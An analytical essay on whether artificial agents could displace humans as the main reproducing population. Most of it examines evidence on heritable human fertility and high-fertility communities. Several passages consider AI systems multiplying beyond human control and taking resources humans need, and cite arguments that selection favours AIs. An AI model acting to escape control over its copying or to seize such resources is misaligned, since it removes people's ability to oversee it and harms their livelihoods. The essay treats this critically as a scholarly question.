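# Could artificial agents displace humans as the main reproducing population?

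## The argument and the ideas it rests on

When offspring resemble their parents, natural selection gives types that have more offspring a larger share of each successive generation. Among humans, this suggests that the low birth rates of rich countries may not last, because people with an inherited inclination to have large families will make up a growing share of the population. Some writers apply the same reasoning to artificial agents, which are software systems that pursue tasks by their own actions, whether or not they control a physical machine. If such systems could make others like themselves, and did so faster than people have children, they might over centuries replace humans as the main reproducing population. A reproducing population here means a set of individuals that produce others like themselves, so that selection can act on the set.

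### Hanson's "Future Fertility"

The economist Robin Hanson put the human half of the argument compactly in *Future Fertility*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. The post is undated, but Hanson added a link to a reply by the economist Bryan Caplan on 24 September, and readers commented on that reply at Econlib (2009) the same day, so the post dates from September 2009. The idea goes back at least to 1930. Collins points out in *Fertility is going to go up* that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher noted the power of higher-fertility groups that year in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*.

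Hanson starts from the puzzle that birth rates fall after countries grow rich, often below replacement fertility, the number of children per woman that keeps a population constant without migration (about 2.1 where mortality is low). Rich people could leave far more descendants than they do, so Hanson thinks their instincts must be responding to modern wealth as if it were some ancestral situation in which small families were an advantage. He admits that nobody understands this well, but observes that a few groups with larger families, among them Hutterites, Hmong and Mormons, are slowly growing as a fraction of the population. The more faithfully their children inherit the behaviour, by genes or by culture, the more such groups will come to dominate. Hanson considers present tastes a poor guide to later ones, and compares them to those of young women who feel sure they want no children and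 find a decade later that they do.

Hanson doesn't forecast the future of any particular group, since it may fragment or dissolve into a larger one. He is confident, however, that if society "continues to be competitive, without strong central coordination", selection will be a powerful influence on fertility over "a thousand to a million years". He grants that a small minority needs a long time to grow and that some nations may forcibly limit births for a while. He also grants, in passing, that descendants may have bodies with designs "encoded not in DNA but in computer files". He draws no special conclusion from this because he thinks selection would work the same way in either medium. The extension of his argument to artificial agents starts from the same idea.

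Hanson argues that, in the long run, a substantial fraction of people will have a heritable inclination to double their numbers at least once a century. Doubling once a century is a modest growth rate of about 0.7% a year, or roughly 2.6 children per woman if generations are 30 years apart. He also claims that economic output cannot keep doubling every century for ever. From these two claims he concludes that income per head must eventually fall towards subsistence.

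As evidence, Hanson cites the fact that humans stayed near subsistence until about 1800, which he attributes mainly to selection for whatever behaviour sustained the largest population. A reader of *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, an early reply to Hanson's series of posts, objected that few historical societies seem to have lived close to that limit, and that a theory about such long timescales is hardly empirical any more. Hanson answered that growth in income per head was very near zero for a million years, as the theory predicts. The answer has some force, but near-zero average growth is a coarse test, because it fits a population that war and disease repeatedly cut back as well as one pressing steadily on its food supply.

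The idea that machines might succeed humanity is much older. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, Samuel Butler wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected people to live on under machine rule much as horses and dogs live under human rule, and he noted that machines still depended on human hands to reproduce. In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) pictured a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He expected machines to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, no longer needing people, and culture to pass from one machine generation to the next without human biology.

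### What selection requires

Selection occurs wherever three conditions hold, whether or not genes are involved, so the idea can be applied to software. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out these conditions, and the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) restates them in *The Selfish Machine*: traits vary, they are heritable, and survival and reproduction differ according to them.

Removing the conditions one at a time shows why each matters. If every couple in a country had exactly two children who lived to do the same, no type could gain on any other. If family sizes ranged from none to eight, but children from large families had no more children than anyone else, large families would supply more than their share of the next generation, but the effect would stop there. The advantage compounds only if the inclination to have large families is passed down. A trait such as eye colour varies and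 is reliably passed down, but if it makes no difference to how many children people raise, it can keep varying for ever without any trend.

Fertility meets the last condition almost automatically, because the trait is itself the number of offspring, though births count only if the children survive and have children in turn. The human argument therefore depends mainly on inheritance, which Hanson allows to be genetic or cultural. Biologists measure genetic inheritance by heritability, the share of the variation in a trait, within one population and environment, that is due to genetic differences. The breeder's equation combines heritability with the strength of selection to predict how much the trait will change in one generation. Cultural transmission is the passing on of behaviour by upbringing, teaching or imitation. Either kind of inheritance can keep a group's families large, but children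 who leave the community may abandon its customs while still carrying its genes.

Fitness here means the expected number of descendants that an individual or type leaves in a given environment. A trait's effect on fitness can change with the environment. For example, a strong sex drive led to many children before contraception but may make little difference after it. Fitness does not imply strength, intelligence or merit. A program that people copy because it is pleasant to use is fit in a market where people do the copying, but it might be quite unfit anywhere else.

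A lineage is an ancestor and all its descendants, biological or digital. Human lineages overlap because every child belongs to two families. Andy McKenzie, commenting on Caplan's reply at Econlib, thought that descendants of prolific families and descendants of restrained ones would probably have children together at some point. A lineage's share of the population therefore makes more sense as a measure for groups that marry mostly among themselves than for one person's descendants. A program that copies itself whole has a single parent, so digital lineages could be easier to tell apart than human ones.

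Another question is whether intelligent machines would belong to the human lineage. Moravec's paper *The Universal Robot* leaves this to the reader's point of view. Humanity will either have produced "a worthy successor" or have transformed itself into something new. In a 1995 interview, reproduced in Elon University's collection of predictions, he called robots "a continuation of us" and said their arrival would no more mean extinction than the arrival of children does. Hanson came to a similar view. In *My Fertility Posts*, a list on Overcoming Bias, he sums up a 2023 entry by saying that evolution should make people wary of rivals but indulgent of descendants, and he counts AI among the descendants. Whether one accepts this may well affect how one feels about the outcome, but either way the biological human share of the total falls as AI systems multiply, because they carry no human genes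 and give birth to no human children.

### How quickly a share can change

Let lineage A begin with A₀ members and grow at a constant rate a, and let lineage B begin with B₀ members and grow at rate b. After t years their sizes are

A(t) = A₀ e^(at) and B(t) = B₀ e^(bt).

Dividing one by the other gives

A(t) / B(t) = (A₀ / B₀) e^((a−b)t).

The ratio of their sizes thus changes by a factor of e^((a−b)t), and only the gap between the two rates matters to it. Whether both lineages are growing, or both shrinking, makes no difference to the shares. If A starts with a share p of the total, the two are equal in size when

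t = ln((1 − p) / p) / (a − b).

If a group makes up 1% of a population and grows by 3% a year while the majority shrinks by 0.5% a year, the group reaches half of the population after about 131 years. This is the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, divided by the difference in growth rates, 0.035. With 30 years between generations, these rates correspond to a little over five children per woman in the minority and about 1.8 in the majority. This gap is very large, and the formula holds it fixed for more than a century.

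In a country of 100 million, the group starts at one million. After 65 years, halfway through the period, it is still only about 9% of the population. At around 80 years it passes one seventh, and its growth begins to outweigh the majority's decline, so the total population, by then down to 77 million, stops shrinking. After 131 years each side has about 51 million members. Another 131 years at the same rates would bring the group to some 2.6 billion people, or 99% of the total, so the rates probably could not stay the same.

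The time a group needs to reach half the population depends heavily on how much faster it grows than its neighbours, and less than one might expect on its starting size. A group that began as one person in a million would need about 395 years, only three times as long as a group that began ten thousand times larger, at 1%. If the difference in growth were half a percentage point a year, the 1% group would need some 920 years, and at a tenth of a point about 4,600. This may explain part of the disagreement over timescales. Hanson speaks of a thousand years or more, whereas the exchange between Caplan and the philosopher Michael Huemer in Bet On It's *Natalism and Liberalism* includes the claim that low fertility "won't last more than a few centuries". To get from 1% to half in 300 years, a group must outgrow its neighbours by about 1.5 points every year and keep nearly all its children.

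The formula applies to copies of a program as well as to people, with a different value for *a*. In both cases it gives the consequence of a lasting difference in growth rates, but no reason to expect the difference to last.

### The five premises

Hanson does not predict in his post that machines will replace people. Reaching that conclusion from the spread of inherited fertility requires assuming a good deal more, and the whole argument needs something like the following premises.

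1. Inherited differences in fertility persist. People inclined to larger families go on passing the inclination to their children, by genes or by upbringing.
2. Artificial agents can form a reproducing population. They make further agents that resemble them, and the differences among them pass down too.
3. People do not keep control of which agents get copied.
4. Agents compete with humans for limited resources, such as energy, land and materials, and win.
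5. Nothing halts or redirects selection for centuries.

Lewontin's conditions cover only the second premise, so the third needs its own evidence. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in "Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans" that AI systems already meet the conditions: the systems vary, each generation builds on the last, and the market discards the weaker ones. Boudry agrees but denies that this makes the systems selfish or dominant, because a population can meet all the conditions while remaining entirely under its breeders' control. The conditions can hold both in human-controlled selection, where people decide which systems to copy, as breeders do with animals, and in uncontrolled selection, where systems spread by their own success in an open environment.

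The premise about resources also appeared early, in a comment on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*. The commenter suggested that once inheritance outside DNA became better at using the available resources, it would compete more effectively with existing organisms, and many people would end up unemployed and dependent on government alms. The people in this example suffer a serious loss of position, but they survive.

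Hanson states the last premise as a condition, and *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* mostly lists ways it might fail. One is a world government that controls population, or what Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, calls a singleton, a world order with one highest-level decision-maker. Another is defences strong enough for single nations to limit their own numbers safely. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* also warns that before calling any outcome inevitable, one should list every way it could fail to happen and then ask what the list has left out. Hanson replied that he was offering best estimates, not near-certainties. That is a reasonable defence of his own post, which has one large condition, but a weaker defence of the extended argument, because there a best estimate also has to survive all the added premises.

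The conclusion doesn't strictly need the first premise, that human fertility is heritable. If agents multiplied beyond human control and took what humans need, they would displace humans whether or not fertility was heritable. In one respect heritable fertility even works against the conclusion, since it raises the human growth rate that the agents have to exceed. But it provides a precedent for selection overturning what people now take for granted about their own numbers. It also makes scarcity more likely, because a growing human population would strain resources by itself, while a shrinking one would leave more for both humans and agents.

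### Two kinds of displacement and three meanings of "main"

Relative displacement is a fall in the human share of some total, such as population, resources or power, even if human numbers hold steady or rise. Absolute displacement is a fall in the number of humans because others take what they need to live and have children. The share formula can show only relative displacement. In the worked case the majority falls from 99 million to 51 million, but this isn't absolute displacement, because the majority's size depends only on b and would have fallen just as much without the minority. For absolute displacement, b would have to fall as the other lineage grows.

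Caplan's reply to Hanson depends on this distinction. He accepts that, among flesh-and-blood humans, prolific families will make up a growing share of the population. But he argues that a family that has fewer children can save the difference and leave it in trust, invested in land or other assets that gain value as population rises. As long as such a family has enough children to replace itself, its descendants will be "increasingly outnumbered" but will not "go extinct".

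Another commenter at Econlib, Tim Tyler, objected that this works only while the total keeps growing exponentially, and that resources in space can grow at most with the cube of time, which exponential growth eventually overtakes. The objection holds if total numbers have a ceiling and one lineage keeps outgrowing the other at the same relative rate, because the slower lineage's share then shrinks towards zero and its numbers must follow. Caplan's thrifty family escapes this only if the gap in growth rates closes at the ceiling because the prolific families run short of means to raise more children while the thrifty family keeps its own. Another reader doubted that the family would be allowed to keep its means, since a large majority with little property tends to find such an arrangement unfair and to vote for sharing. If agents take the place of the prolific families, a similar question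 is whether humans could keep the land, energy and income they live on once they are outnumbered.

"Main" is also ambiguous. It may mean the most numerous population, the one that holds most of the resources, or the one with the power to decide what happens, including who may reproduce. A population can be one of these without being the others. Chickens outnumber people several times over, but nobody thinks they have displaced humanity, because people own the farms and decide how many chickens there will be. Butler imagined nearly the reverse, a world in which machines hold supremacy while humans survive and are "probably better off" than before.

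Number is the least informative of the three for software, because the count depends on the unit. A million running copies of one program could count as a million agents or as one. A discussion under *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* showed how much the choice of unit matters, noting that human wealth per cell is comparable to that of bacteria and that a future mind might treat what look like separate workers as parts of itself. Energy, land and income are easier to measure, and they more directly affect whether people can raise children.

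The premises the argument needs depend on what "displace" means. For agents to become the most numerous population, they need only be able to reproduce and have a high enough growth rate. This could happen while people still chose every copy, if they wanted a great many. For agents to hold most of the resources or most of the power, people must also have lost control of the copying or given up control of what the copies own and decide. Absolute displacement requires the most, because agents would have to take resources that humans cannot do without, with nobody able to stop them for as long as the process lasted.

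## Whether inherited fertility will raise human birth rates

The first premise is that people inclined to have large families will keep passing that inclination to their children, both genetically and culturally. If the genetic part is true, birth rates in rich countries should tend to rise even without a change in policy or custom. Official forecasts don't include this effect. The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) estimates that the world's total fertility rate was 2.2 in 2024 and projects that it will fall to 1.8 by 2100. This rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if current birth rates at each age stayed the same.

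### Why fertility became heritable

The heritability of fertility should in theory be close to zero. A gene variant that gives its carriers more surviving children spreads until nearly everyone has it, after which it explains none of the differences between people. Selection uses up variation fastest in traits closely tied to reproduction, and no trait is more closely tied to it than number of children. Consistent with this, the demographer Michael Murphy found in 1999 that before birth rates fell, parents' family sizes were almost unrelated to those of their grown children. Early death and widowhood may explain some of the weak relationship, since they make family size partly a matter of luck.

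Collins and Richards (2012) explain in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* that a change of environment can make heritability rise again. Their example is a gene variant for low salt retention, which made little difference in Africa but spread quickly once people moved to cooler places where retaining salt was a disadvantage. Higher incomes, paid work for women and reliable contraception may have had a similar effect on variants that influence how many children people want or how they respond to not having them.

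The contraceptive pill shows how many traits could affect fertility. Collins points out that its effect on a woman's fertility depends on whether she wants children, whether she remembers to take it, how well it works in her body and whether side effects make her stop. Genes could influence any of these. The desire for children already affected family size before the pill. Differences in how women's bodies would respond to the drug also existed, but they could not affect family size until the pill became part of the environment.

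On this account, high heritability of fertility is temporary. It appears when the environment changes and declines as selection removes the variants that now lead to small families, unless something else changes first.

### Estimates from families, twins and genomes

Fisher made the earliest estimate of the heritability of fertility in 1930. He found that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had borne, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had borne. A daughter gets half her genes from her mother and about a quarter from each grandmother, so if only genes mattered, the grandmother's effect would be half the mother's, close to what Fisher found. Doubling the mother's figure gives his heritability estimate of about 0.4.

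If daughters had simply copied their mothers' family size, the grandmother's effect should have been only about 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.04. Fisher's inference from this is reasonable but not conclusive, because a religious or class tradition would produce the same pattern if it lost half its strength in each generation and was only loosely reflected in family size.

Twin studies try to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so researchers attribute any extra similarity between identical twins to genes. The simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. This estimate will be too high if identical twins also influence each other more than fraternal twins do, for example by starting families at the same time.

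*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, a 2019 paper by Collins and the economist Lionel Page, contains most of the published estimates of how heritable fertility is. It cites a study of Danish twins by Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen. Among women born between 1870 and 1910, heritability was near zero before birth rates began to fall and between 0.4 and 0.5 during the decline. It was still substantial among twins born between 1953 and 1964. Another Danish twin study attributed slightly more than a quarter of the variation in fertility to genes, and an American study of relatives found a median heritability of 0.33. In low-fertility populations, genes generally explained more of the variation than siblings' shared upbringing did.

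Collins and Page report Murphy's average for modern societies, about 0.2, as a heritability, whereas Collins and Richards describe it as the relationship between the fertility of parents and children. These are different quantities, so it is unclear what the figure measures. A correlation of 0.2 between one parent and a child would imply a heritability of about 0.4 if genes alone produced it, and zero if upbringing alone did.

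Genomic studies avoid some of these difficulties by comparing people who are not related. Tropf and colleagues (2015) found that unrelated people who share more of the common gene variants also have more similar numbers of children. These people did not grow up in the same home, so a shared upbringing cannot explain the result. But the method misses rare variants, and for many traits it gives lower estimates of heritability than twin studies do. Collins and Page cite the study as support for a genetic effect but do not report how large an effect it found. They take their range of 0.2 to 0.4 from the family and twin research.

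In a Danish sample of people born in 1968 and 1969, the 8.8% who had four or more siblings accounted for 15.1% of the births to the group by the end of 1994. The group was then only about 26 years old, so the figure may reflect how early people from large families have children as much as how many they eventually have. Other studies that Collins and Page cite found that people with more children also have more grandchildren, in nearly direct proportion, which suggests that children from large families do not have fewer children themselves.

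### Collins and Page's forecast

Some heritability is enough for selection to act, but how fast fertility rises depends on the genetics. In one of Collins and Richards's models, a change in the environment cuts average fertility from 3.6 to 1.8, but carriers of a high-fertility variant are immune. If 1% of people are immune at the start, average fertility is back above replacement within seven generations when one copy of the variant is enough for immunity, and after 19 when two are needed. If 40% are immune at the start, fertility passes replacement after one generation in both cases. Nobody knows which case is closest to reality.

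Collins and Page avoid the problem by modelling fertility itself rather than particular genes. They start from the method that the United Nations uses for its own projections, which divides the history of a country's fertility into a phase of high birth rates, a phase of decline and a phase after the decline. They keep the UN's treatment of the decline and change only what follows it. In the UN's model, fertility after the decline tends back to a long-term average for the country:

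f(t+1) − μ = ρ (f(t) − μ) + ε

Here f(t) is the total fertility rate in one five-year period, μ is the long-term average, ρ is the fraction of the gap between f(t) and μ that remains five years later, and ε is a random disturbance. Without random disturbances, if μ were 1.8 and ρ 0.9, a country at 1.3 would rise to 1.35 after five years and then approach 1.8 more and more slowly, never passing it.

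Collins and Page replace this with the breeder's equation, in this form:

f(t+1) = f(t) + (h²/g) (θ(t) − f(t)) + ε

The symbol h² stands for heritability, which they set at 0.3, the middle of their range. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?*, Robert VerBruggen says the heritability is squared, but h² is already the heritability, so the number to enter is 0.3, not 0.09. The divisor g is the number of five-year periods in a generation, which they take to be six. The remaining term, θ, is the size of the family that the average child comes from.

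The average child comes from a family with more children than the average woman has, because large families account for more of the children and childless women account for none. If one woman has one child and another has three, the women average two children each. Three of the four children come from a family of three and one comes from a family of one, so the average family size across the children is 2.5.

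Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when births fall at random among women who all have the same expected number. At an average of 1.5 children it looks like this:

| Children per woman | Share of women | Share of all children |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 22% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 3 | 13% | 25% |
| 4 | 5% | 13% |
| 5 or more | 2% | 7% |

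In this example, the average child comes from a family of 2.5 children, one more than the average woman has. For any distribution, the average child's family size, θ, exceeds the mean number of children per woman by the variance divided by the mean. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the gap under this assumption is always one.

Fertility rises by 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 children per generation, or 0.05 every five years. A country at 1.5 children per woman reaches 1.8 after one generation and 2.1, about replacement, after two generations, or about 60 years. The same arithmetic roughly reproduces Collins and Page's published result for Europe. Starting from about 1.6 in 2010–15 and adding 0.05 seventeen times gives 2.45 for 2095–2100, compared with their median of 2.46.

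Their median results for the end of the century differ from those of the UN's method as follows.

| | UN method | With heritability |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European fertility | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American fertility | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
| European population | 660 million | 800 million |
| North American population | 500 million | 650 million |

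The two methods' forecasts for Africa hardly differ, since fertility in most African countries would be falling for much of the century, and both methods treat that decline alike. In Collins and Page's forecast, Asia's population holds steady after 2050, whereas it shrinks under the UN's method. Collins and Page put the chance that world population stabilises this century below 5%, compared with 30% in an earlier study that used the UN's method.

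The difference grows after 2100. If fertility stays at 1.5 children per woman, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before, and the sixth is 13% as large as the first group of parents. If fertility instead rises by 0.3 children per woman with each generation, generation size falls to about 61% of that first group's before recovering, and the sixth generation is nearly 30% larger than the first group. The genetic inheritance of fertility could therefore determine whether the human population shrinks for centuries or only for a few generations.

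Two of the assumptions matter a great deal over such periods. One is that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution. VerBruggen regrets that Collins and Page did not use each country's actual family sizes, although he notes research showing that the Poisson distribution fits them well. Where most women have one or two children and few have none or many, the variance is smaller and selection is weaker. For example, with a mean of 1.5 children and a variance of 1.2, fertility would rise by 0.24 children per generation instead of 0.3.

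The other assumption is that heritability stays at 0.3. The equation has no ceiling, so a country with a fertility rate of 1.5 would reach 4.5 after ten generations and still be rising. In Collins and Richards's genetic models, however, the rise ends at the old level of 3.6, when the low-fertility variants have disappeared. A constant 0.3 may be acceptable for a forecast to 2100, but it is hard to defend over many centuries because selection would use up much of the variation it acts on.

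### Birth rates since 2015

Collins and Page's projections start from 2010–15, so they can now be compared with about a decade of births. For countries past the decline, the equation implies a rise of about 0.1 children per woman over that decade. Collins and Richards had earlier gone further, proposing that the recovery of fertility in developed countries from 1.56 in the late 1990s to 1.66 in 2005–10 was the start of a broad return to levels above replacement.

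There has been no broad return to higher fertility. The United Nations reports very low fertility "with no sign of reversal in many low-fertility countries", and rates below 1.0 children per woman in China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, has lowered its long-term fertility assumptions since its previous projections, and its low and high variants of 1.22 and 1.62 imply a central figure of 1.42. Collins and Page's median projection for world fertility falls from 2.52 in 2010–15 to 2.21 at the end of the century, but the actual rate was already about 2.2 in 2024.

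Some of the sharpest falls in fertility have been in countries that are not rich. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a study by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who put the 2025 rate at 1.51 children per woman for Mexico, 1.35 for Iran, 1.01 for Colombia and 0.87 for Thailand. They also found falling long-term trends in 219 of 236 countries and territories between 1950 and 2023, with an average loss of about 0.062 children per woman each year. Selection in Collins and Page's equation adds 0.01 a year, about a sixth as much. At that rate, or 0.3 per generation, Thailand would need about four generations, or more than 120 years, to get back to 2.1.

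That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the average includes many countries still in the phase of decline, where Collins and Page do not apply the equation. But the forecast is hard to refute because of how countries enter the next phase. Under the rule in the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, a country leaves the phase of decline only when its fertility, averaged over five-year periods, has fallen below 2 and then risen twice in a row. If this rule also decides when the breeder's equation takes over, a country where fertility keeps falling can never be evidence against the forecast. The UN's forecast has a related weakness, because its long-term averages come from countries where fertility has already recovered.

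The total fertility rate is also an imperfect guide to how many children women end up having. If women have the same number of children but later in life, the rate falls while the average age at childbearing is rising and recovers when it stops. Women in low-fertility countries have been postponing births for decades. In 1994 the average age at childbearing was below 30 in every country with fertility below 2.1, and by 2024 it was above 30 in two thirds of them. Postponement could explain part of the recent fall in the rate, and slower postponement could explain part of the recovery that Collins and Richards took for the start of a long rise.

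The UN's latest projections are lower than those Collins and Page set out to correct. Its figure for world population in 2100 fell from 11.21 billion in the 2015 edition to 10.18 billion in the 2024 edition, which projects a peak of 10.29 billion in 2084. The UN now puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. The 2024 edition is still the newest because budget cuts have delayed the 2026 edition until 2027, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think even these figures are too high and expect a peak of about nine billion around 2056 if current trends continue.

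The UN's 95% range for world fertility in 2100 is 1.6 to 2.2 births per woman, with a less than 10% chance that it will exceed 2.1. Collins and Page's forecast of 2.21 is at the very top of that range. The UN's method leaves out heritability, so its range isn't independent evidence against their forecast. Actual birth rates are better evidence, and they have moved in the opposite direction from the forecast.

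Falling birth rates don't show that selection has stopped, because selection could be raising fertility by 0.01 a year while other factors lower it by much more. Comparing groups would be a better test than looking at national averages. Collins suggested that fertility should recover first among the descendants of wealthier families, since the wealthy were generally the first to have fewer children, and later among the descendants of recent immigrants from high-fertility countries.

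### When the environment keeps changing

The breeder's equation predicts one generation of change from conditions in that generation. Applying it over several generations assumes that the same genes will keep having the same effect. A heritability estimate cannot establish this, because it measures how much genetic differences matter in one population under one set of conditions. The Danish twin estimates varied between near zero and 0.5 within a few decades, as conditions changed but the gene pool stayed much the same.

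Even a constant heritability would not guarantee a rise in fertility, because different genes might influence it in each generation. Suppose that heritability stays at 0.3, but the genetic influences on fertility in the parents' generation have a correlation of only 0.5 with those in their children's. The expected rise is then 0.15 per generation instead of 0.3, and going from 1.5 to 2.1 takes four generations instead of two. If the correlation is zero, selection among the parents does not raise their children's fertility.

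There is some evidence that this is a real problem. Collins and Page cite later work by Tropf and colleagues on 31,396 people in six countries, which suggests that the genes affecting fertility differ between countries. If they partly differ between neighbouring rich countries, different genes may also matter by 2100. The direction of selection can change too. Wealthier people tended to have more children before birth rates fell and now tend to have fewer, at least among women. A trait that helped people become rich would have spread in the past but might be declining now.

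Collins and Page assume in their simulations that no new shocks or ways of life will lower fertility beyond what the historical data already contain. They admit that such changes are plausible, such as new reproductive technology, changes to work through robotics and AI, and virtual reality attractive enough to alter how people spend time together. In 2013 Collins wrote that his and Richards's instinct was that most of the shocks had already played out in the developed world, but conceded that they could be wrong. Recent declines in fertility have gone against that instinct. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick consider housing costs, economic uncertainty, changing norms and smartphones as causes of these declines, and conclude that none of them is sufficient alone.

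Collins and Page reply that fertility can recover even if the environment keeps changing. People in rich countries already have almost complete control over whether they have children, and those who still have large families are by definition people whom existing pressures have not deterred. As their descendants become more common, another pressure of the same kind should have less effect. Only something that deters people in a new way could keep average fertility down.

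This is probably right about repeated shocks of the same kind, and it is the best reason to expect an eventual recovery. But the recent declines suggest that new kinds of deterrents to having children appear often, and selection needs several generations to respond to each one. Collins and Page themselves cite a model by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist in which a steady supply of new lifestyles keeps fertility low. Such changes would completely offset selection if they lowered fertility by just 0.3 children per generation. World fertility fell by more than three times that amount between 1990 and 2024. Hanson's horizon of a thousand years or more allows far more time for both selection and environmental change.

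## Whether high-fertility communities will become the majority

Under the first premise, parents can pass on a tendency to have large families through culture as well as genes, and the Hutterites and Mormons whom Hanson mentioned are religious communities. Culture may act faster than genes, because a closed community passes on a whole way of life at once, including its rules about marriage and contraception. But cultural inheritance can fail within a single generation if the children leave.

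### The Amish and the Haredim

Writers on this subject usually cite the Amish and the Haredim, who both have far more children than their neighbours. The Amish are a Christian group in North America who live apart from modern society and restrict the technology they use. The Haredim are strictly Orthodox Jews, most of whom live in Israel and the United States.

A draft paper by Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran, quoted in iSteve's *Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran have a rough draft* (2014), traces the growth of the Amish from about 200 founders to some 5,000 descendants by 1920 and 280,000 by 2013. Amish families have more than six children on average. Between 10% and 15% of young people leave the community, down from 18–24% in the past.

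The community grew from 5,000 to 280,000 in 93 years, which is about 4.3% a year, or a doubling every 16 years. Family sizes and the share of children who leave imply slower growth today. If each couple has six children and 13% of them leave, 5.2 remain for every two parents, so the community grows 2.6-fold each generation. With 30-year generations, that is 3.2% a year, or a doubling every 22 years. A reader in a discussion on Overcoming Bias gives the same doubling time. Growth may have been faster in the past because families were even larger or people married younger, or it may only appear faster because the 1920 count missed people.

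The Amish made up about 0.09% of the American population in 2013. If they kept growing by 3.2% a year and the rest of the country stayed the same size, they would be half the population after about 220 years. There would then be more than 300 million Amish, and nobody knows whether a community that lives largely by farming, crafts and small businesses could keep its customs at that size.

The Haredim may face this problem sooner, because they are already a sizeable minority in Israel. Many Haredi men there study religious texts full time, and their families rely partly on public support. As the Haredi share of the population rises, there are fewer outsiders to support each Haredi family, so working habits or family sizes may have to change.

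### The case for a takeover

The political scientist Eric Kaufmann made the best-known version of the case in his 2010 book *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* He argued that strict religious groups have many children and keep most of them in the faith, so their growth will eventually outweigh the loss of other people from religion. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* cited the Amish to dispute the opposite view, that religion will decline faster than such groups grow.

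The commenter drew on Harpending and Cochran's argument about who leaves. Young Amish adults can try life outside during a period called Rumspringa before deciding whether to stay. If those who leave are the ones least suited to Amish life, each new generation of parents will be somewhat better suited to it than the last. Fewer children should then leave over time, as has happened. But leaving may have become rarer for other reasons. For example, a larger community offers more marriage partners and employers, which would encourage people to stay without any genetic change.

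Hanson now estimates that the world's population and economy will fall for several centuries, "with innovation grinding to a halt", according to a reader of the blog Jabberwocking who quotes him. He expects "Amish-like insular fertile subcultures" to end the decline, much as Christians came to dominate the Roman Empire. The reader objects that "assert" would be a better word than "estimate". The objection has some merit, because the length of the decline depends on birth rates and the rates at which people leave these communities, which nobody can predict over centuries.

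In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson questions the confidence of Caplan and others that selection will soon end the fall in population. He finds it suspicious that selection did not reverse the decline of the Greek and Roman empires, or the fall in fertility of the past few centuries, but would be strong enough to do so now. One reader replied with a survey of classical demography, which suggests that the Roman Empire's population was nearly stationary and that only the elite may have limited their families. If so, Rome is a poor test, because most Romans did not have low fertility that selection could have reversed. The past few centuries are more relevant, but people have had highly effective contraception for only about two generations.

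Caplan's own view relies more on genes than on closed communities. In *American Fertility Still Runs in Families*, published on Bet On It, he argues that upbringing has little or no effect on how many children people have, and that fertility now runs in families almost entirely for genetic reasons. If he is right, young people who leave the Amish take their genes with them and raise birth rates elsewhere, so their leaving matters much less than it would if the cause were cultural.

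Genes alone are unlikely to explain why the Amish have such large families. Their ancestors came from the same parts of Europe as those of many other Americans, who now have about a third as many children. Twin studies may find little effect of upbringing because they mostly compare people who share the same laws, schools and customs. Growing up in a community with its own schools and marriage rules might matter a lot even if differences between ordinary households do not.

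### Low fertility as a lifestyle that spreads

One co-author of Collins and Page's forecast also replied to Hanson, arguing that anyone who expects culture to keep fertility low must explain how it can keep counteracting an effect that builds up with every generation. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) offer a possible answer in *Correlations in fertility across generations*. They treat the fall in fertility as the spread of new lifestyles, such as ones built around education or a career, that leave less room for children.

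*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reviews this work alongside other cultural explanations. In the model, people inherit their preferences from their parents but can also copy a lifestyle from their peers. A new lifestyle can therefore spread within a generation to everyone inclined to adopt it, while the inclination itself becomes more or less common only as the families who have it grow or shrink.

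Suppose everyone has three children until a new lifestyle appears, and 80% of people are inclined to adopt it. If adopters have 1.5 children and everyone else still has three, average fertility drops from 3 to 1.8. But adopters have half as many children as the others, and children inherit their parents' inclinations, so the share of people inclined to adopt the lifestyle falls to 67% in the next generation, then to 50% and 33%. Average fertility rises to 2, then 2.25 and 2.5, and eventually returns to three.

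In Kolk and colleagues' model, fertility falls quickly after a single new lifestyle appears and then recovers. Low fertility may persist, however, if new lifestyles keep arriving rapidly.

Closed communities might escape this because they keep out most new lifestyles, whatever their content. One reader on Overcoming Bias doubts it, arguing that ideas that lead people to have few children spread more easily, since people with fewer children have more time and money for preaching and teaching, and that culture changes much faster than genes. Another reader replies that Amish beliefs are incompatible with such ideas. Who is right depends largely on how many of the children stay in these communities.

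### What happens when children leave

*Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) shows that a population can shrink for ever even if it contains a group with fertility above replacement and children tend to follow their parents' fertility. Kolk and colleagues' explanation requires a series of new lifestyles, but this can happen with just two types of people whose behaviour never changes.

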